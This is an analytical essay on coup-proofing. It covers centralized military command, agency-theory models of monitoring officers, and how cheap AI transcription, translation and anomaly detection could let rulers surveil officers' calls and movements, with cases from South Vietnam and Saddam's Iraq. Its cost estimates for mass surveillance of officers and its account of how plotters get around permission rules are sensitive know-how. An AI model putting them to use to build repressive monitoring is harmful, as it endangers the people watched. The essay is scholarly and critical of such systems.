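# Fear of coups as a motive for centralizing military command with AI

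## Why rulers fear their officers and centralize command

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the ruler. Rulers who expect one take precautions, which political scientists call coup-proofing. A common precaution is to take decisions away from officers in the field. Under centralized command, a battalion needs permission from headquarters, or even from the palace, to move, train or open fire. Delegation instead lets subordinate commanders decide without asking first. Armies that fight well tend to delegate a good deal, so a ruler who refuses to do so may make himself safer but lose battles. Central control also takes labour, because somebody has to read the reports, grant the permissions and watch the officers. Artificial intelligence (AI) and other software can take over part of that work, which could make this old practice of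 dictators easier to follow.

### How often coups happen

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presented a dataset that researchers still use and Powell and Thyne still update. On the data page, Powell counts an attempt as successful if the plotters, or people acting for them, hold power for at least seven days. The definition of a coup excludes popular uprisings and foreign invasions, so the Tanzanian army's removal of the Ugandan president Idi Amin in 1979 does not count.

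The largest registry of coups is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, which covers 1945 to early 2026. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Excluding conspiracies, a little over half of the attempts succeeded. Powell and Thyne's data contain fewer attempts but show a similar success rate. Using their data, the regional news site Noon Post reports 492 attempts worldwide since the 1950s, and the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 removals of leaders by coup between 1950 and 2024. The totals differ partly because the Cline Center includes events that Powell and Thyne examined and rejected. Powell has also announced substantial revisions, so none of these figures is final.

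Africa accounts for 220 of the coup attempts in the Powell and Thyne data, 109 of them successful, according to Africa in Fact's *Why coups persist in Africa*. Attempts have become rarer worldwide in recent decades, but a larger share of them succeed. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* lists eleven military takeovers in Africa between 2020 and the end of 2025, two each in Mali and Burkina Faso and one each in seven other countries. A coup attempt in Benin failed in December 2025 when regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened, Africa Defense Forum reported.

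The most recent case is Niger, whose ruler, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took power in a coup in July 2023. On the night of 28–29 August 2026, soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the state television station and an air base in the capital, Niamey. Janes (2026), in *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government*, cites a Reuters report that troops from bases at Ouallam, Tera and Dosso, all outside the capital, took part. The shooting began at about 1 a.m., and by early evening the presidential guard had retaken the air base with help from Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary force, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026). It remains unclear whether the soldiers meant to take power, and the title of the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) leaves both possibilities open. Powell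 has provisionally recorded the event as a coup attempt.

### The guardianship dilemma

Tiani survived because some armed men stayed loyal when others did not. A ruler cannot easily know beforehand which soldiers will be loyal, but he still needs soldiers, and an army strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

Scholars disagree about how much the dilemma constrains rulers. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) models a coup in which officers who overthrow the government must then defeat whoever threatens the state. A stronger foreign threat makes a coup less attractive, so a dangerous neighbour can make an army more loyal.

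*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) adds a second way soldiers can betray a ruler. Besides seizing power themselves, they can stand aside during a popular uprising or rebellion. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for the second reason. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to take risks for the ruler. The exception is when a radical movement threatens the whole ruling elite, including the officers.

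If Paine is right, centralized command solves only part of the ruler's problem. Requiring central approval for troop movements can keep a tank battalion in its barracks, but it cannot make the battalion fire on a crowd. Officers whom the system has trained to wait for orders can also use that training as an excuse to delay.

### Quinlivan's list

The standard account of how rulers protect themselves is by James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria and found five practices in all three:

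1. Rulers fill the posts from which a coup could start with relatives and with members of trusted ethnic or religious groups.
2. They build a second armed force parallel to the regular army, a form of counterbalancing, which means dividing armed power among rivals so that none can seize the state alone.
3. They run several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watch the army and each other and have separate lines to the leadership.
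4. They encourage "expertness", meaning technical skill, in the regular army.
5. They find the money for all of this.

Syria shows why the list attracted attention. Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups there between 1949 and 1970, including three in 1949. Hafez al-Asad then took power in November 1970 and still held it when Quinlivan wrote. A later article, *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, draws a less favorable conclusion from the region's record between 1950 and 2013. It finds that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of coups and gives a ruler more time, but that the risk of a coup stays high however long he lasts.

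Quinlivan also calculated that trusted kin are too few to staff a ruler's forces. The Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, made up about 12 percent of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of the population. If every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, they would supply 13.7 men per 1,000 inhabitants, or 18.4 if men in their forties joined too. Keeping order in Northern Ireland during its conflict took about 20 per 1,000. A field army needs even more men. A community with Iraq's age structure must have more than 70,000 members to fill the lower ranks of one division, about 10,000 men, even if every man aged 20 to 39 serves. Saddam Hussein's own tribe was about 0.1 percent of Iraqis. A ruler who faces a real foreign enemy therefore has to arm people outside his circle of trust and find some way to control them.

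### Talmadge's two armies

Quinlivan does not list command, but the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge puts it near the centre of her own list. Her *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016) compares armies in four areas of practice and describes two ideal types, one built to win conventional wars and one built to prevent coups.

| Area | Army built for war | Army built to prevent coups |
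| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | Performance in war or exercises decides; officers who fail lose their commands | Loyalty, family and sect decide; proven skill in combat can harm a career |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, in small units and large ones | Restricted, with few units at a time, little or no live fire, and special limits near the capital |
| Command arrangements | Field commanders decide a great deal, and each soldier answers to one chain of command | Headquarters decides even tactical matters; leaders control key units personally; officers change posts often |
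| Information management | Reports travel up, down and sideways | Officers may not share information sideways, bad news does not travel up, and security services listen |

Few armies match either column exactly. Talmadge places North Vietnam, Israel and the United States close to the first, and Iraq under Saddam for much of his rule, Argentina under its 1976–1983 junta and the Soviet Union of 1937–1941 in the second. The harm that the second column's practices do in battle is a separate question, covered by statistical studies of defeat in war.

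Several of those states had dangerous foreign enemies, which makes their choice puzzling. Talmadge explains it by the speed of coups. Insurgencies and protests grow slowly, and even most invasions leave some time to adapt, but a coup is over in hours, and a ruler who underestimates the danger rarely gets a second chance. So rulers who face both threats will almost always guard against the coup first. This is in tension with McMahon and Slantchev's argument that a strong enemy should make the army safer to trust. Talmadge does allow that leaders may shift priorities once they are convinced that the foreign enemy threatens the regime more than their own officers do, and she points to Stalin's partial change of course as the war with Germany went on.

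Nobody can observe a ruler's fear directly, so Talmadge uses two indicators of coup risk. The first is the strength of the regime's political institutions. Where one man dominates both army and state, a rival can take power by arresting or killing him and perhaps his immediate circle. Military dictatorships face a similar danger because their founders have already shown other officers how to seize power. Single-party states tend to be much safer. Weak democracies also have coups, and Talmadge counts three in Turkey, two in Pakistan and four in Bangladesh. The second indicator is the history of relations between rulers and officers. The clearest sign of risk is a coup or attempted coup within living memory. Others include an officer corps left behind by a colonial power, a deep social divide between rulers and officers, and open insubordination.

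South Vietnam had nearly all of these. Its first leader, Ngo Dinh Diem, took over an army whose chief of staff was a French citizen who boasted in 1954 that he could start a coup by picking up the telephone. Officers tried to overthrow Diem in 1960, two pilots bombed his palace in 1962, and a coup removed him in November 1963.

### Do frightened rulers want skilled officers?

Talmadge contradicts Quinlivan on whether rulers who fear coups encourage military skill. Quinlivan argues, in a passage Talmadge quotes, that skilled officers understand how risky a coup is, so they are less likely to try one and easier to detect if they do. Talmadge argues that these rulers suppress skill, because an officer who wins battles can also run a conspiracy and has men who will follow him.

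Talmadge's evidence from South Vietnam is strong on promotion. In 1957 the head of the American advisory mission complained that officers who did their jobs efficiently lost their posts. After the war Tran Van Don, a South Vietnamese general, said that President Nguyen Van Thieu kept good men out of high command for fear that they would mount a coup. The army also trained little, but the reason is less clear. In the first half of 1969, 66 percent of its manoeuvre battalions did no training. Jeffrey Clarke, whose history of the American advisory effort Talmadge quotes, wrote of a 1966 retraining programme that commanders had no interest in training and found excuses to avoid it. This could reflect laziness as easily as a policy of preventing coups.

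Quinlivan and Talmadge may also be describing rulers in different positions. Quinlivan's rulers had paid for strong parallel forces, and a ruler with a loyal second army can perhaps risk having a competent regular one. Talmadge doubts this, since even a good paramilitary force might not beat a professional army in a fight for the capital. She also cites Erica De Bruin's research, which suggests that counterbalancing makes coup attempts fail more often without making them rarer. Evidence from one country cannot settle the dispute. The dispute matters for centralization because a ruler who suppresses skill ends up with officers who do need instructions from above, so incompetence and distrust both lead to centralized command.

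### How centralized command stops a plot

Quinlivan borrows his account of a coup from the strategist Edward Luttwak, in which plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to take control of the rest from the government. The plotters must move quickly, because everyone else has to accept the new authorities before loyal units react. A ruler can therefore interfere at several points.

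Coup plotters have to move troops. In an army that delegates command, a colonel can move a battalion at night and call it an exercise. Where every movement needs approval from the top, he must either deceive headquarters or move without permission, and an unauthorized movement gives him away. Talmadge makes the related point that training gives officers a pretext for placing weapons and units where they could seize power. If Reuters was right about Niger, somebody had to coordinate three garrisons and get their men into the capital by one in the morning. Requiring approval for troop movements is meant to expose that kind of preparation.

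A colonel plotting a coup needs other commanders to join him, because one battalion can seldom hold a capital. He must sound out his peers without knowing which of them will report him. A ruler makes this dangerous by requiring officers to communicate through their superiors and forbidding them to contact each other directly. Frequent changes of post also mean that the colonel hardly knows the other commanders or his own men.

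Coup plotters need, above all, time to act before the government can respond. Talmadge's central argument about command is that delegation gives them this time, because officers can turn their units on the government before political leaders realize what is happening. Requiring approval from above is meant to prevent this by slowing officers down, but it delays a company commander under fire as much as a conspirator. It also does not always work, since Diem ran a personal chain of command from the palace and his generals still overthrew him.

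### Telling fear from efficiency

Centralized command alone proves little about a ruler's motive. A general staff may hold decisions at the top because its junior officers lack training, or because it has too few aircraft to share out. It would also be circular to infer fear from the command system and then use that fear to explain the system. Talmadge's indicators help avoid this problem because institutions and past coups can be observed without looking at the army's organization. The details of the control matter more than the amount, and South Vietnam provides an example of each detail worth checking.

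If fear of coups leads rulers to centralize command, they should control units near the capital more tightly than those far away. South Vietnam's 1st Division, which guarded the territory next to the North, far from Saigon, followed war-fighting practices so closely that Talmadge finds it nearly indistinguishable from its North Vietnamese counterparts. This evidence is only suggestive, because the division also faced the heaviest conventional threat and so had the strongest military reasons to fight well.

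Fear of coups can also shape how rulers command their strongest units. In South Vietnam, Diem and Thieu didn't give their best troops the most latitude, as efficiency would suggest. They kept the airborne troops, marines and rangers under separate chains of command, so that if one turned against the regime they could call on the others. Many armies hold elite troops in a central reserve, so central control alone doesn't show that a ruler fears a coup. A better sign is that these forces can't work together once they reach the battlefield. South Vietnam's elite forces had trouble even communicating with each other.

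Duplicate chains of command are harder to justify as efficient, because a ruler who centralizes for efficiency wants one clear line from top to bottom. Diem sent orders from the palace directly to corps and division commanders, bypassing the defence ministry, the general staff and the field commands, and officers often received orders from several authorities at once.

The most telling sign that a ruler fears his officers is a ban on communication between neighbouring units. Such units fight a foreign enemy much better when they share reports, yet Thieu's government forbade even informal communication among officers. The same test applies to a modern command network. If the network is meant to help the army fight faster, a division should be able to see what the division beside it sees. If only headquarters can see both, the ruler's suspicion of his officers is the better explanation.

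Democracies also centralize command, usually for reasons unrelated to coups. Lyndon Johnson's White House chose bombing targets in North Vietnam largely because it feared drawing in China or the Soviet Union, and American presidents keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. This kind of control depends on the political risk of the target, not on how close the unit is to the capital or how popular its commander is. Even so, no single sign proves that fear of a coup is the motive. The United States divided the air war over North Vietnam between its air force and its navy more because of rivalry between the services than any fear of a coup.

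## Monitoring officers, and what happens when it becomes cheap

An order that no battalion may move without approval deters only officers who expect the ruler to find out if they break it. Monitoring is any method he uses to find out, from an informer in the officers' mess to a tracker on a truck. Political scientists study it with agency theory, which comes from economics and deals with how a principal, such as an employer, gets an agent with different interests to do what he wants. Here the ruler is the principal and the officer is the agent. Peter Feaver of Duke University developed the best-known military version in *Armed Servants* (2003). He wrote about the United States, where a coup was not the worry, so his version needs changes before it fits a ruler who fears one.

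### Working and shirking

Feaver says that officers are "working" when they do what the civilians want and "shirking" when they don't. *Agency Theory*, an article that asks whether Feaver's ideas suit African states, stresses that an army energetically pursuing its own policy is shirking too. In *About Face*, Swain (2014) says Feaver's definition covers incompetence, insolence, and carrying out orders in a way that weakens the civilians' power to decide later. Officers can also shirk when they give advice. A general who dislikes a mission can exaggerate the threat or the number of troops the mission needs.

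Civilians can monitor officers more or less intrusively. The least intrusive methods are choosing carefully whom to admit and promote, and relying on what Feaver calls "fire alarms": journalists, think tanks or rival services that have their own reasons to report misconduct. "Police patrols" are more intrusive and include audits, inspections and compulsory reports. The most intrusive step is to take back delegated authority. Since officers value autonomy, civilians can also reward good behaviour by offering to watch less closely. A dictator has fewer of these options. If he has silenced the press, his remaining fire alarms are mostly rival security services, so he needs many patrols.

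Feaver's main addition to the economic theory concerns punishment. Economists usually assume that a principal punishes any agent he catches, but an army can resist punishment. Feaver lists five kinds: closer monitoring, cuts to budgets and privileges, dismissal or early retirement, military courts, and extralegal action, which ranges from a private rebuke to Stalin's shooting of thousands of officers. These punishments deter officers only if officers expect them.

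The simplest version of the theory fits in one line. An officer obeys when

chance of detection × expected punishment > gain from disobeying.

Suppose an officer gains 1 by disobeying and loses 10 if he is punished, and his superiors catch half of all offenders. (The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative unless a source is cited.) If he is sure they will punish him when they catch him, he expects to lose 5 by disobeying, so he obeys. If he thinks there is only a one in ten chance that they will dare to punish him, he expects to lose 0.5, so he disobeys, even though they are watching him just as closely.

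### What Feaver found in the United States

The dominant theory before Feaver came from Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1957 that civilians control an army best by leaving professional officers alone in military matters, in return for which the officers stay out of politics. Feaver found that this did not describe the Cold War. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) summarises his finding that civilians habitually intruded into military affairs and often disagreed with the officers, yet the officers mostly did what civilians told them to. Intrusive monitoring was fairly easy, and officers expected to be punished for disobeying because President Truman, though unpopular, had dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, a national hero.

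In the 1990s civilians still monitored the military intrusively, but it shirked. Civilian and military preferences had moved further apart, and a 1986 law had given more power to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a post then held by the popular General Colin Powell. President Clinton's uneasy relations with the armed forces also made punishment unlikely. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares MacArthur, whom Truman removed for insubordination, with Powell, who kept his post after helping to defeat Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

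These findings fit the theory well, but monitoring is hard to measure, which may make the fit too easy. Owens reports that civilians monitored the military intrusively in the 1990s, but also writes in the same article that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years. Still, the contrast between the two periods suggests that better monitoring doesn't make officers obey if they doubt that anyone will punish them.

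Feaver was cautious about applying any of this to countries where coups happen, because he argued that the power to punish officers depends on their willingness to accept punishment. American officers have recently shown that willingness. Since January 2025 the Defense Department has removed or retired early the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the army and the navy and many others, Just Security reports. In a discussion published by Lawfare, the defence scholar Kori Schake said that about 18 three- and four-star generals had been dismissed, and that they packed up their offices and became civilians. In a coup-prone state, a dismissed general may instead turn to his old division for support, and Feaver notes that attempts to punish an army have often set off coups.

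But Feaver also called a coup "the ultimate in shirking", since the agent makes himself the principal. *Agency Theory* accordingly argues that the framework applies wherever a civilian government and an army still compete for control, even if the army accepts no duty to obey. That seems right, but the simple condition for obedience still has to change, because it assumes that whoever punishes disobedience stays in office.

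### Why a coup is a different bet

Monitoring helps against a coup only if it detects the plot before it succeeds, because officers who take power control any investigation and escape punishment. A general who leaks a document to the press, by contrast, may still lose his post months later, when an investigation identifies him.

Let d be the chance that the ruler detects the plot before it starts, and p the chance that an undetected coup succeeds. Success is worth V to the officer, and failure or detection costs him L. If he stays loyal, his position is worth −u, so a large u means that he expects a bad future. A plotter wins only if the ruler misses the plot and the coup then works, which has probability (1 − d)p. Every other outcome costs him L. His expected payoff from plotting is therefore (1 − d)pV − [1 − (1 − d)p]L, which simplifies to (1 − d)p(V + L) − L. He plots if this is more than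 −u, that is, if

(1 − d)p > (L − u)/(V + L).

Take p = 0.6 and V = L = 1. An officer who is content enough (u = 0) plots only if (1 − d) × 0.6 is more than 0.5, so a detection chance of 17 percent deters him. If he expects the ruler to purge him and u = 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.3, and deterring him takes a detection chance of 50 percent. The table adds an officer in a post he values, an officer close to despair, and a weaker regime in which an undetected coup works 80 percent of the time.

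| Officer's present position | Detection needed if p = 0.6 | Detection needed if p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worth +0.2 (secure and well paid) | 0% | 25% |
| Worth 0 | 17% | 38% |
| Worth −0.4 (expects a purge) | 50% | 63% |
| Worth −0.8 (expects ruin) | 83% | 88% |

A ruler needs far less monitoring when he makes his officers feel safe than when he frightens them. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) reaches a related result by extending a well-known model in which a ruler keeps power by paying off an inner circle. Members who are sure of their places under him, but not after a coup, will stay loyal for smaller payoffs than members who are equally unsure either way. Purges therefore increase both the payoffs and the monitoring a ruler needs.

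The Cline Center's counts of successful coups, failed attempts and conspiracies allow a rough estimate of d and p. If each conspiracy is a plot that the ruler caught in time, then d is about 24 percent, p is about 54 percent, and a plotter's overall chance of success is about 41 percent. With V = L, a coup would then tempt only officers whose u is above roughly 0.19, so on these assumptions typical plotters were already unhappy or saw more to gain than to lose. The estimate is crude because rulers invent conspiracies to justify purges, and the counts miss plots that were abandoned without being discovered.

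The formula also treats the plotter as acting alone. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) estimates a model of coups from cross-country data and separates three influences: the benefit of taking part in a successful coup, the strength of the regime, and the quality of potential participants' information. The first two correspond roughly to V and p. Information matters because each participant has to judge whether enough others will join.

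Recruiting those others risks exposing the plot. If each person the colonel approaches has a 5 percent chance of giving him away, four approaches give a 19 percent chance of detection, enough to deter the contented officer in the example. Deterring the officer who expects a purge takes fourteen approaches. A ruler who can raise the risk of each approach, for instance by recording calls, makes even a small conspiracy dangerous for the plotters.

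### What AI makes cheaper

Secret police have long been able to tap telephones, but listening to the calls was the expensive part. If a ruler wanted to hear every call of 10,000 officers who each spend two hours a day on the phone, the 20,000 hours of audio a day would require 2,500 listeners working eight-hour shifts, some of whom must know minority languages. When OpenAI released its gpt-4o-mini-transcribe model in March 2025, it estimated the price at 0.3 US cents per minute of audio. At that price, transcribing the same calls would cost about $3,600 a day, or $1.3 million a year. A security service would probably not send its officers' calls to an American company, but it could run an open model such as Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, on its own computers.

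Language models can translate transcripts of officers' calls and search them for a name, a place or a change of subject. Location tracking is also cheap, because phones and vehicles already report their positions and software can compare each route with the day's orders. Anomaly detection software learns normal patterns and can flag departures from them, such as a colonel phoning a commander he has never called before or a depot issuing fuel at night. Much of this is ordinary statistics that predates recent AI, but recent models can also process speech and free text, which used to require people.

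None of this shows the ruler what an officer intends. A battalion on the wrong road may be heading for the palace or avoiding a broken bridge. *Principled Agents* (2017) argues that each of the four American services interprets ambiguous policy through its own culture, so even honest officers can act differently on the same instruction without any defiance. The polygraph is an older attempt to have a machine judge honesty. It records pulse, breathing and sweating, which fear can raise in honest people too. Polygraph tests have nonetheless become routine at the Pentagon, according to Raw Story's *Insiders sound alarm as Pentagon loyalty purge goes off the rails*, a second-hand account of CNN reporting.

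Officers also adapt to monitoring. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026) models an inspector who pays a running cost to watch agents and cannot see directly whether the current risk is high or low. The agents decide whether to misbehave based on how closely they expect him to watch. A ruler with cheap monitoring software faces a similar problem. An empty list of suspicious calls may mean that no officer is plotting, or that the plotters have stopped using phones.

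Errors matter more here than in ordinary law enforcement, as the coup formula shows. Suppose a loyal officer has a chance f of being falsely accused, which would ruin him as thoroughly as a failed coup, and his position is otherwise worth 0. Then u = fL, and with p = 0.6 and V = L = 1 the officer stays loyal only if (1 − d)/(1 − f) is no more than 0.83. The ruler therefore has to keep a plotter's chance of escaping detection at or below 83 percent of a loyal officer's chance of escaping false accusation. If he raises detection from 17 to 50 percent but false accusations rise from 0 to 40 percent, the ratio is still 0.83 and he has gained nothing.

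Small errors add up to rates like that. If software caught half of all plotters and wrongly flagged 1 percent of loyal officers each month, the first month's list in an army with 10,000 officers and 10 plotters would hold about 5 plotters and 100 loyal officers. Over five years, a loyal officer would have a 45 percent chance of appearing on a list. If the ruler purged everyone flagged, the ratio would be 0.5/0.55, or 0.91, and plotting would be the better choice. A ruler who investigates before punishing can lower f, but investigating requires judging intent, which the software didn't make cheaper.

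### More control, or more delegation

Cheap monitoring leads to two opposed predictions, and the first is that rulers will control more from above. In management, span of control is the number of subordinates one person can effectively supervise, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as a central question for overseeing AI systems as well. This limit has always forced commanders to delegate, even when they preferred not to. If software reads the reports and sorts the requests, a small staff near the ruler can decide matters it once had to leave to a colonel.

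Some American evidence supports this. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, compared limited uses of force from different technological eras. They argue that as monitoring improves and officers see their autonomy disappearing, they bargain harder, though tacitly, over how many resources the president will commit. An officer who can no longer decide how to fight has more reason to dispute the terms on which he is sent to fight. The comparison rests on a few cases from a country without coups, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any forecast about dictators.

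The other prediction is that cheap monitoring will let rulers delegate more. A ruler who withholds authority because he cannot see how officers use it has less reason to do so once software keeps a full record. He can let a brigade commander decide and check afterwards. *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* supports this idea formally by showing that, in a range of settings, a principal does best to investigate an agent only when results fall below some critical level. Research on companies also partly supports the prediction. *Too Big to Monitor?* (2025) reviews a 2007 model of how information technology shifts decisions between headquarters and local managers, and its finding that firms decentralize more when they are nearer the technological frontier or in more varied environments.

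A ruler can check an officer's conduct afterwards for some kinds of misconduct, but not for a successful coup. If a commander wastes ammunition on a distant front, the ruler can review the record and replace him. He cannot do that once the commander has overthrown him. An investigation triggered by poor results would also miss a skilled plotter, whose battalion may be the best in the army until the night of the coup. Monitoring can replace the need for permission to move troops only if the alarm reaches loyal forces, and they respond, before the plotters arrive. If a garrison is an hour's drive from the palace, a report that takes two hours comes too late. The most likely outcome is therefore that a frightened ruler delegates the decisions that cannot topple him and uses the new software to control more closely those that can. No study has yet tested this on regimes that fear coups.

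AI monitoring also makes delegation less effective as a reward. In Feaver's account, civilians can reward officers by watching them less, and *More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly 2021) describes American practice in the same terms, with the government giving working officers more autonomy and taking it from shirking ones. This reward depends on officers noticing the difference. They can tell when inspectors stop coming but not whether software has stopped reading their messages, so a promise of trust from a ruler who owns such software is worth less to them.

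### Unmeasured work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out a general objection to close monitoring. Employees usually have several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may neglect their students' curiosity and character. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who values the unmeasured work may do better with weak incentives or a flat wage.

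Software can easily count on-time reports, vehicles in their assigned places and calls made through approved channels. It has much more trouble measuring initiative, candour or trust between neighbouring commanders. An officer whose career depends on never being flagged for an anomaly will avoid doing anything unusual, even when a battle requires it. The American war in Vietnam is a familiar warning about managing by numbers. According to an article from the Niskanen Center, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara judged progress by quantitative measures that people could easily manipulate. Officials who fear dismissal described a similar problem in CNN reporting relayed by Raw Story. They spoke of paralysis, in a building where people survive by avoiding the defence secretary's attention. These are anonymous complaints from people with a grievance, but the theory predicts that frightened agents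 will avoid attention.

A ruler who cares more about coups than about battles might accept this drawback. But Holmström and Milgrom's argument also applies to loyalty, which is hard to measure too. If he promotes officers for clean phone records and enthusiastic speeches, he will get both, but a careful plotter can supply them too.

### Watching the watchers

A ruler needs to know whether the person who runs the monitoring system does so honestly. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that hands monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent catches. If the agent checks a tenth of the officers' conduct, a hundred officers might misbehave and he would catch ten. If he checks half, only twenty might misbehave, and he would still catch ten, so the ruler can't tell from the number caught how closely he is monitoring. The paper shows that when several levels of monitoring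 would produce the same number of catches, the authority can get only the lowest of them. It also shows that harsher punishment can weaken deterrence, because it reduces the maximum level of monitoring the authority can get.

AI changes this problem but doesn't remove it. Software replaces most of the 2,500 listeners in the earlier example, who could shirk, gossip or take bribes, with a few dozen engineers and analysts, each of whom matters much more. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on using AI to support decisions, describes a distinction from agency theory between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A ruler who reads only a list of suspects has formal authority over his officers, but the analyst who can add or delete a name has much of the real authority.

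The analysts may also stop checking what the software produces. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose how much of a task to hand to AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. Very small differences in workers' ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. Some check carefully and do better than before. Others rationally hand over too much and check too little, which makes their work worse for the institution even if the AI improves the basic success rate. The result is theoretical and concerns ordinary workplaces. Analysts in a security service have an additional reason to neglect checks, since one who clears a man who later attempts a coup is in far more danger than one who lets an innocent man be punished.

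The overlapping security agencies on Quinlivan's list are the traditional answer to this problem. Overlap works only if the agencies make different mistakes. Agencies with separate networks of informers usually do, but two agencies that run the same software on the same phone records will tend to flag the same innocent officers and miss the same plotters.

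## Permission from the top to move troops and release ammunition

A permission rule depends less than monitoring does on somebody's judgement about who is disloyal. If every unit needs approval from the top to leave its barracks, draw fuel or take live ammunition, the ruler can concentrate on officers who act without asking.

### What a plotter has to ask for

A colonel who wants to seize the palace with a tank battalion based 100 kilometres from the capital first needs an excuse to have his crews awake and out of barracks. Restrictions on exercises take away the obvious excuse.

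The colonel also needs fuel. The T-72, a Soviet tank that Saddam Hussein's best divisions used, can drive more than 400 kilometres on full fuel. Rationing therefore stops the colonel only if his tanks are kept less than about a quarter full, which would also keep them from reaching the border quickly.

Live ammunition is easier to restrict than troop movement, because a peacetime battalion doesn't need it every day. It can stay in a depot under another officer, who makes the battalion's commander sign for it, state a purpose and return what isn't fired. Troops without ammunition might still bluff their way into a television station, but they can't beat palace guards who are willing to shoot. The control is much weaker against an assassin, who needs only a few rounds. Soldiers in the Cairo military parade of 6 October 1981 had orders not to carry live ammunition, but Lieutenant Khalid al-Islambouli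 smuggled some in and led the attack that killed President Anwar Sadat.

When troop movements need permission from the top, the colonel must submit a request naming the unit, route, destination and hour. The request passes through brigade, division and general staff to an office the ruler trusts. An officer who approves a movement that is part of a plot may share the plotter's punishment, so each has a reason to ask questions. If the reviewers at these four levels each have an independent 10 percent chance of seeing through the colonel's story, the chance that at least one does is 34 percent. In the coup model from the discussion of monitoring, that chance of detection deters a contented officer but not one who expects a purge.

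The colonel could also move his tanks without asking permission. To catch this, checkpoints, bridge guards and neighbouring garrisons need a list of approved movements, and orders to report any column that isn't on it. At 25 kilometres an hour, his tanks would take four hours to reach the capital, and a report from the first checkpoint would give the ruler most of that time to block the roads.

### Diem's radio van

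Diem controlled when South Vietnam's units fought as well as where they went. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge, 2011) describes how his personal chain of command relied on a radio van in the palace garden, from which he could reach even combat regiments. He was especially slow to authorize operations that might cost lives, because he believed that losses in failed offensives had caused the coup attempt against him in 1960. Talmadge considers this belief mistaken, but the habits it created outlasted Diem. James Lawton Collins, an American general who served in South Vietnam, wrote that few officers who had risen under Diem would do anything "in the absence of detailed orders".

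The 1960 attempt also shows why a ruler can't freeze all troop movement. Three airborne battalions and a marine battalion turned on Diem, and he survived because other divisions came to the capital to defend him. A ruler in that position has to stop some units and speed up others within a few hours. A direct radio link to the regiments suits that task because it bypasses the general staff, who may be part of the plot.

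The same arrangements worked badly in battle. In January 1963 the South Vietnamese army tried to trap a guerrilla force near the hamlet of Ap Bac in the Mekong Delta. Colonel Bui Dinh Dam, the local division commander, planned the attack and was in charge of it. His plan relied on thirteen armoured carriers and two task forces of the Civil Guard, a provincial militia. These were under Major Lam Quang Tho, the province chief, who answered to the interior department, so Dam could not give him orders. About 1,200 government soldiers attacked roughly 350 guerrillas, who escaped that night. The government side had about 63 dead and 109 wounded. Talmadge attributes the army's poor tactics to the way politicians had organized it. The attack had other problems too, since intelligence had reported fewer than half the guerrillas who were there and Dam had never led the division in battle before.

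The system failed in 1963, when the palace itself approved some of the troop movements that brought Diem down. His brother Ngo Dinh Nhu had heard rumours of a coup and planned to stage a sham one to expose the plotters. He chose General Ton That Dinh, who commanded the region and had the family's trust, to move troops around Saigon for it. Dinh had already joined the real plotters, so he could shift units with the palace's approval. Meanwhile, an ally took over the division south of the city and kept the ferries on the Saigon side of the Mekong, where loyal troops farther south could not use them.

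### The rings around Baghdad

Saddam Hussein also restricted where units could go. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), based on captured documents and interviews with his former commanders, describes how he placed his forces in concentric rings, with the regular army on the outside and the more trusted Republican Guard closer in. Only the Special Republican Guard could enter Baghdad. According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), it recruited many of its men from Saddam's tribe and from Tikrit and two other towns, and trained them in street fighting.

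According to an analysis from the Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, staff officers in a headquarters could launch a coup against Saddam but not sustain it against organized loyal troops. Sustaining one took at least a division of combat units close to Baghdad. The regular army was too far away, so only the Republican Guard was a realistic base for a coup. *The Republican Guard, Al-Haris Al-Jamhuri*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the Guard as a screen between the army and the capital that Saddam also kept outside the city, so that no Guard unit could act against him. Members of the Guard did take part in at least one failed coup attempt in the 1990s.

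Inside the rings, even minor peacetime movements needed several overlapping approvals, often including Saddam's. One senior officer complained that Guard commanders could not "so much as start a tank without permission". The Guard's headquarters could also move a division and tell its corps commander only just before it left. Security services kept neighbouring units from coordinating their defence plans, and the commander of the Guard's I Corps had to send his own reconnaissance troops to learn which Iraqi units were on his flanks.

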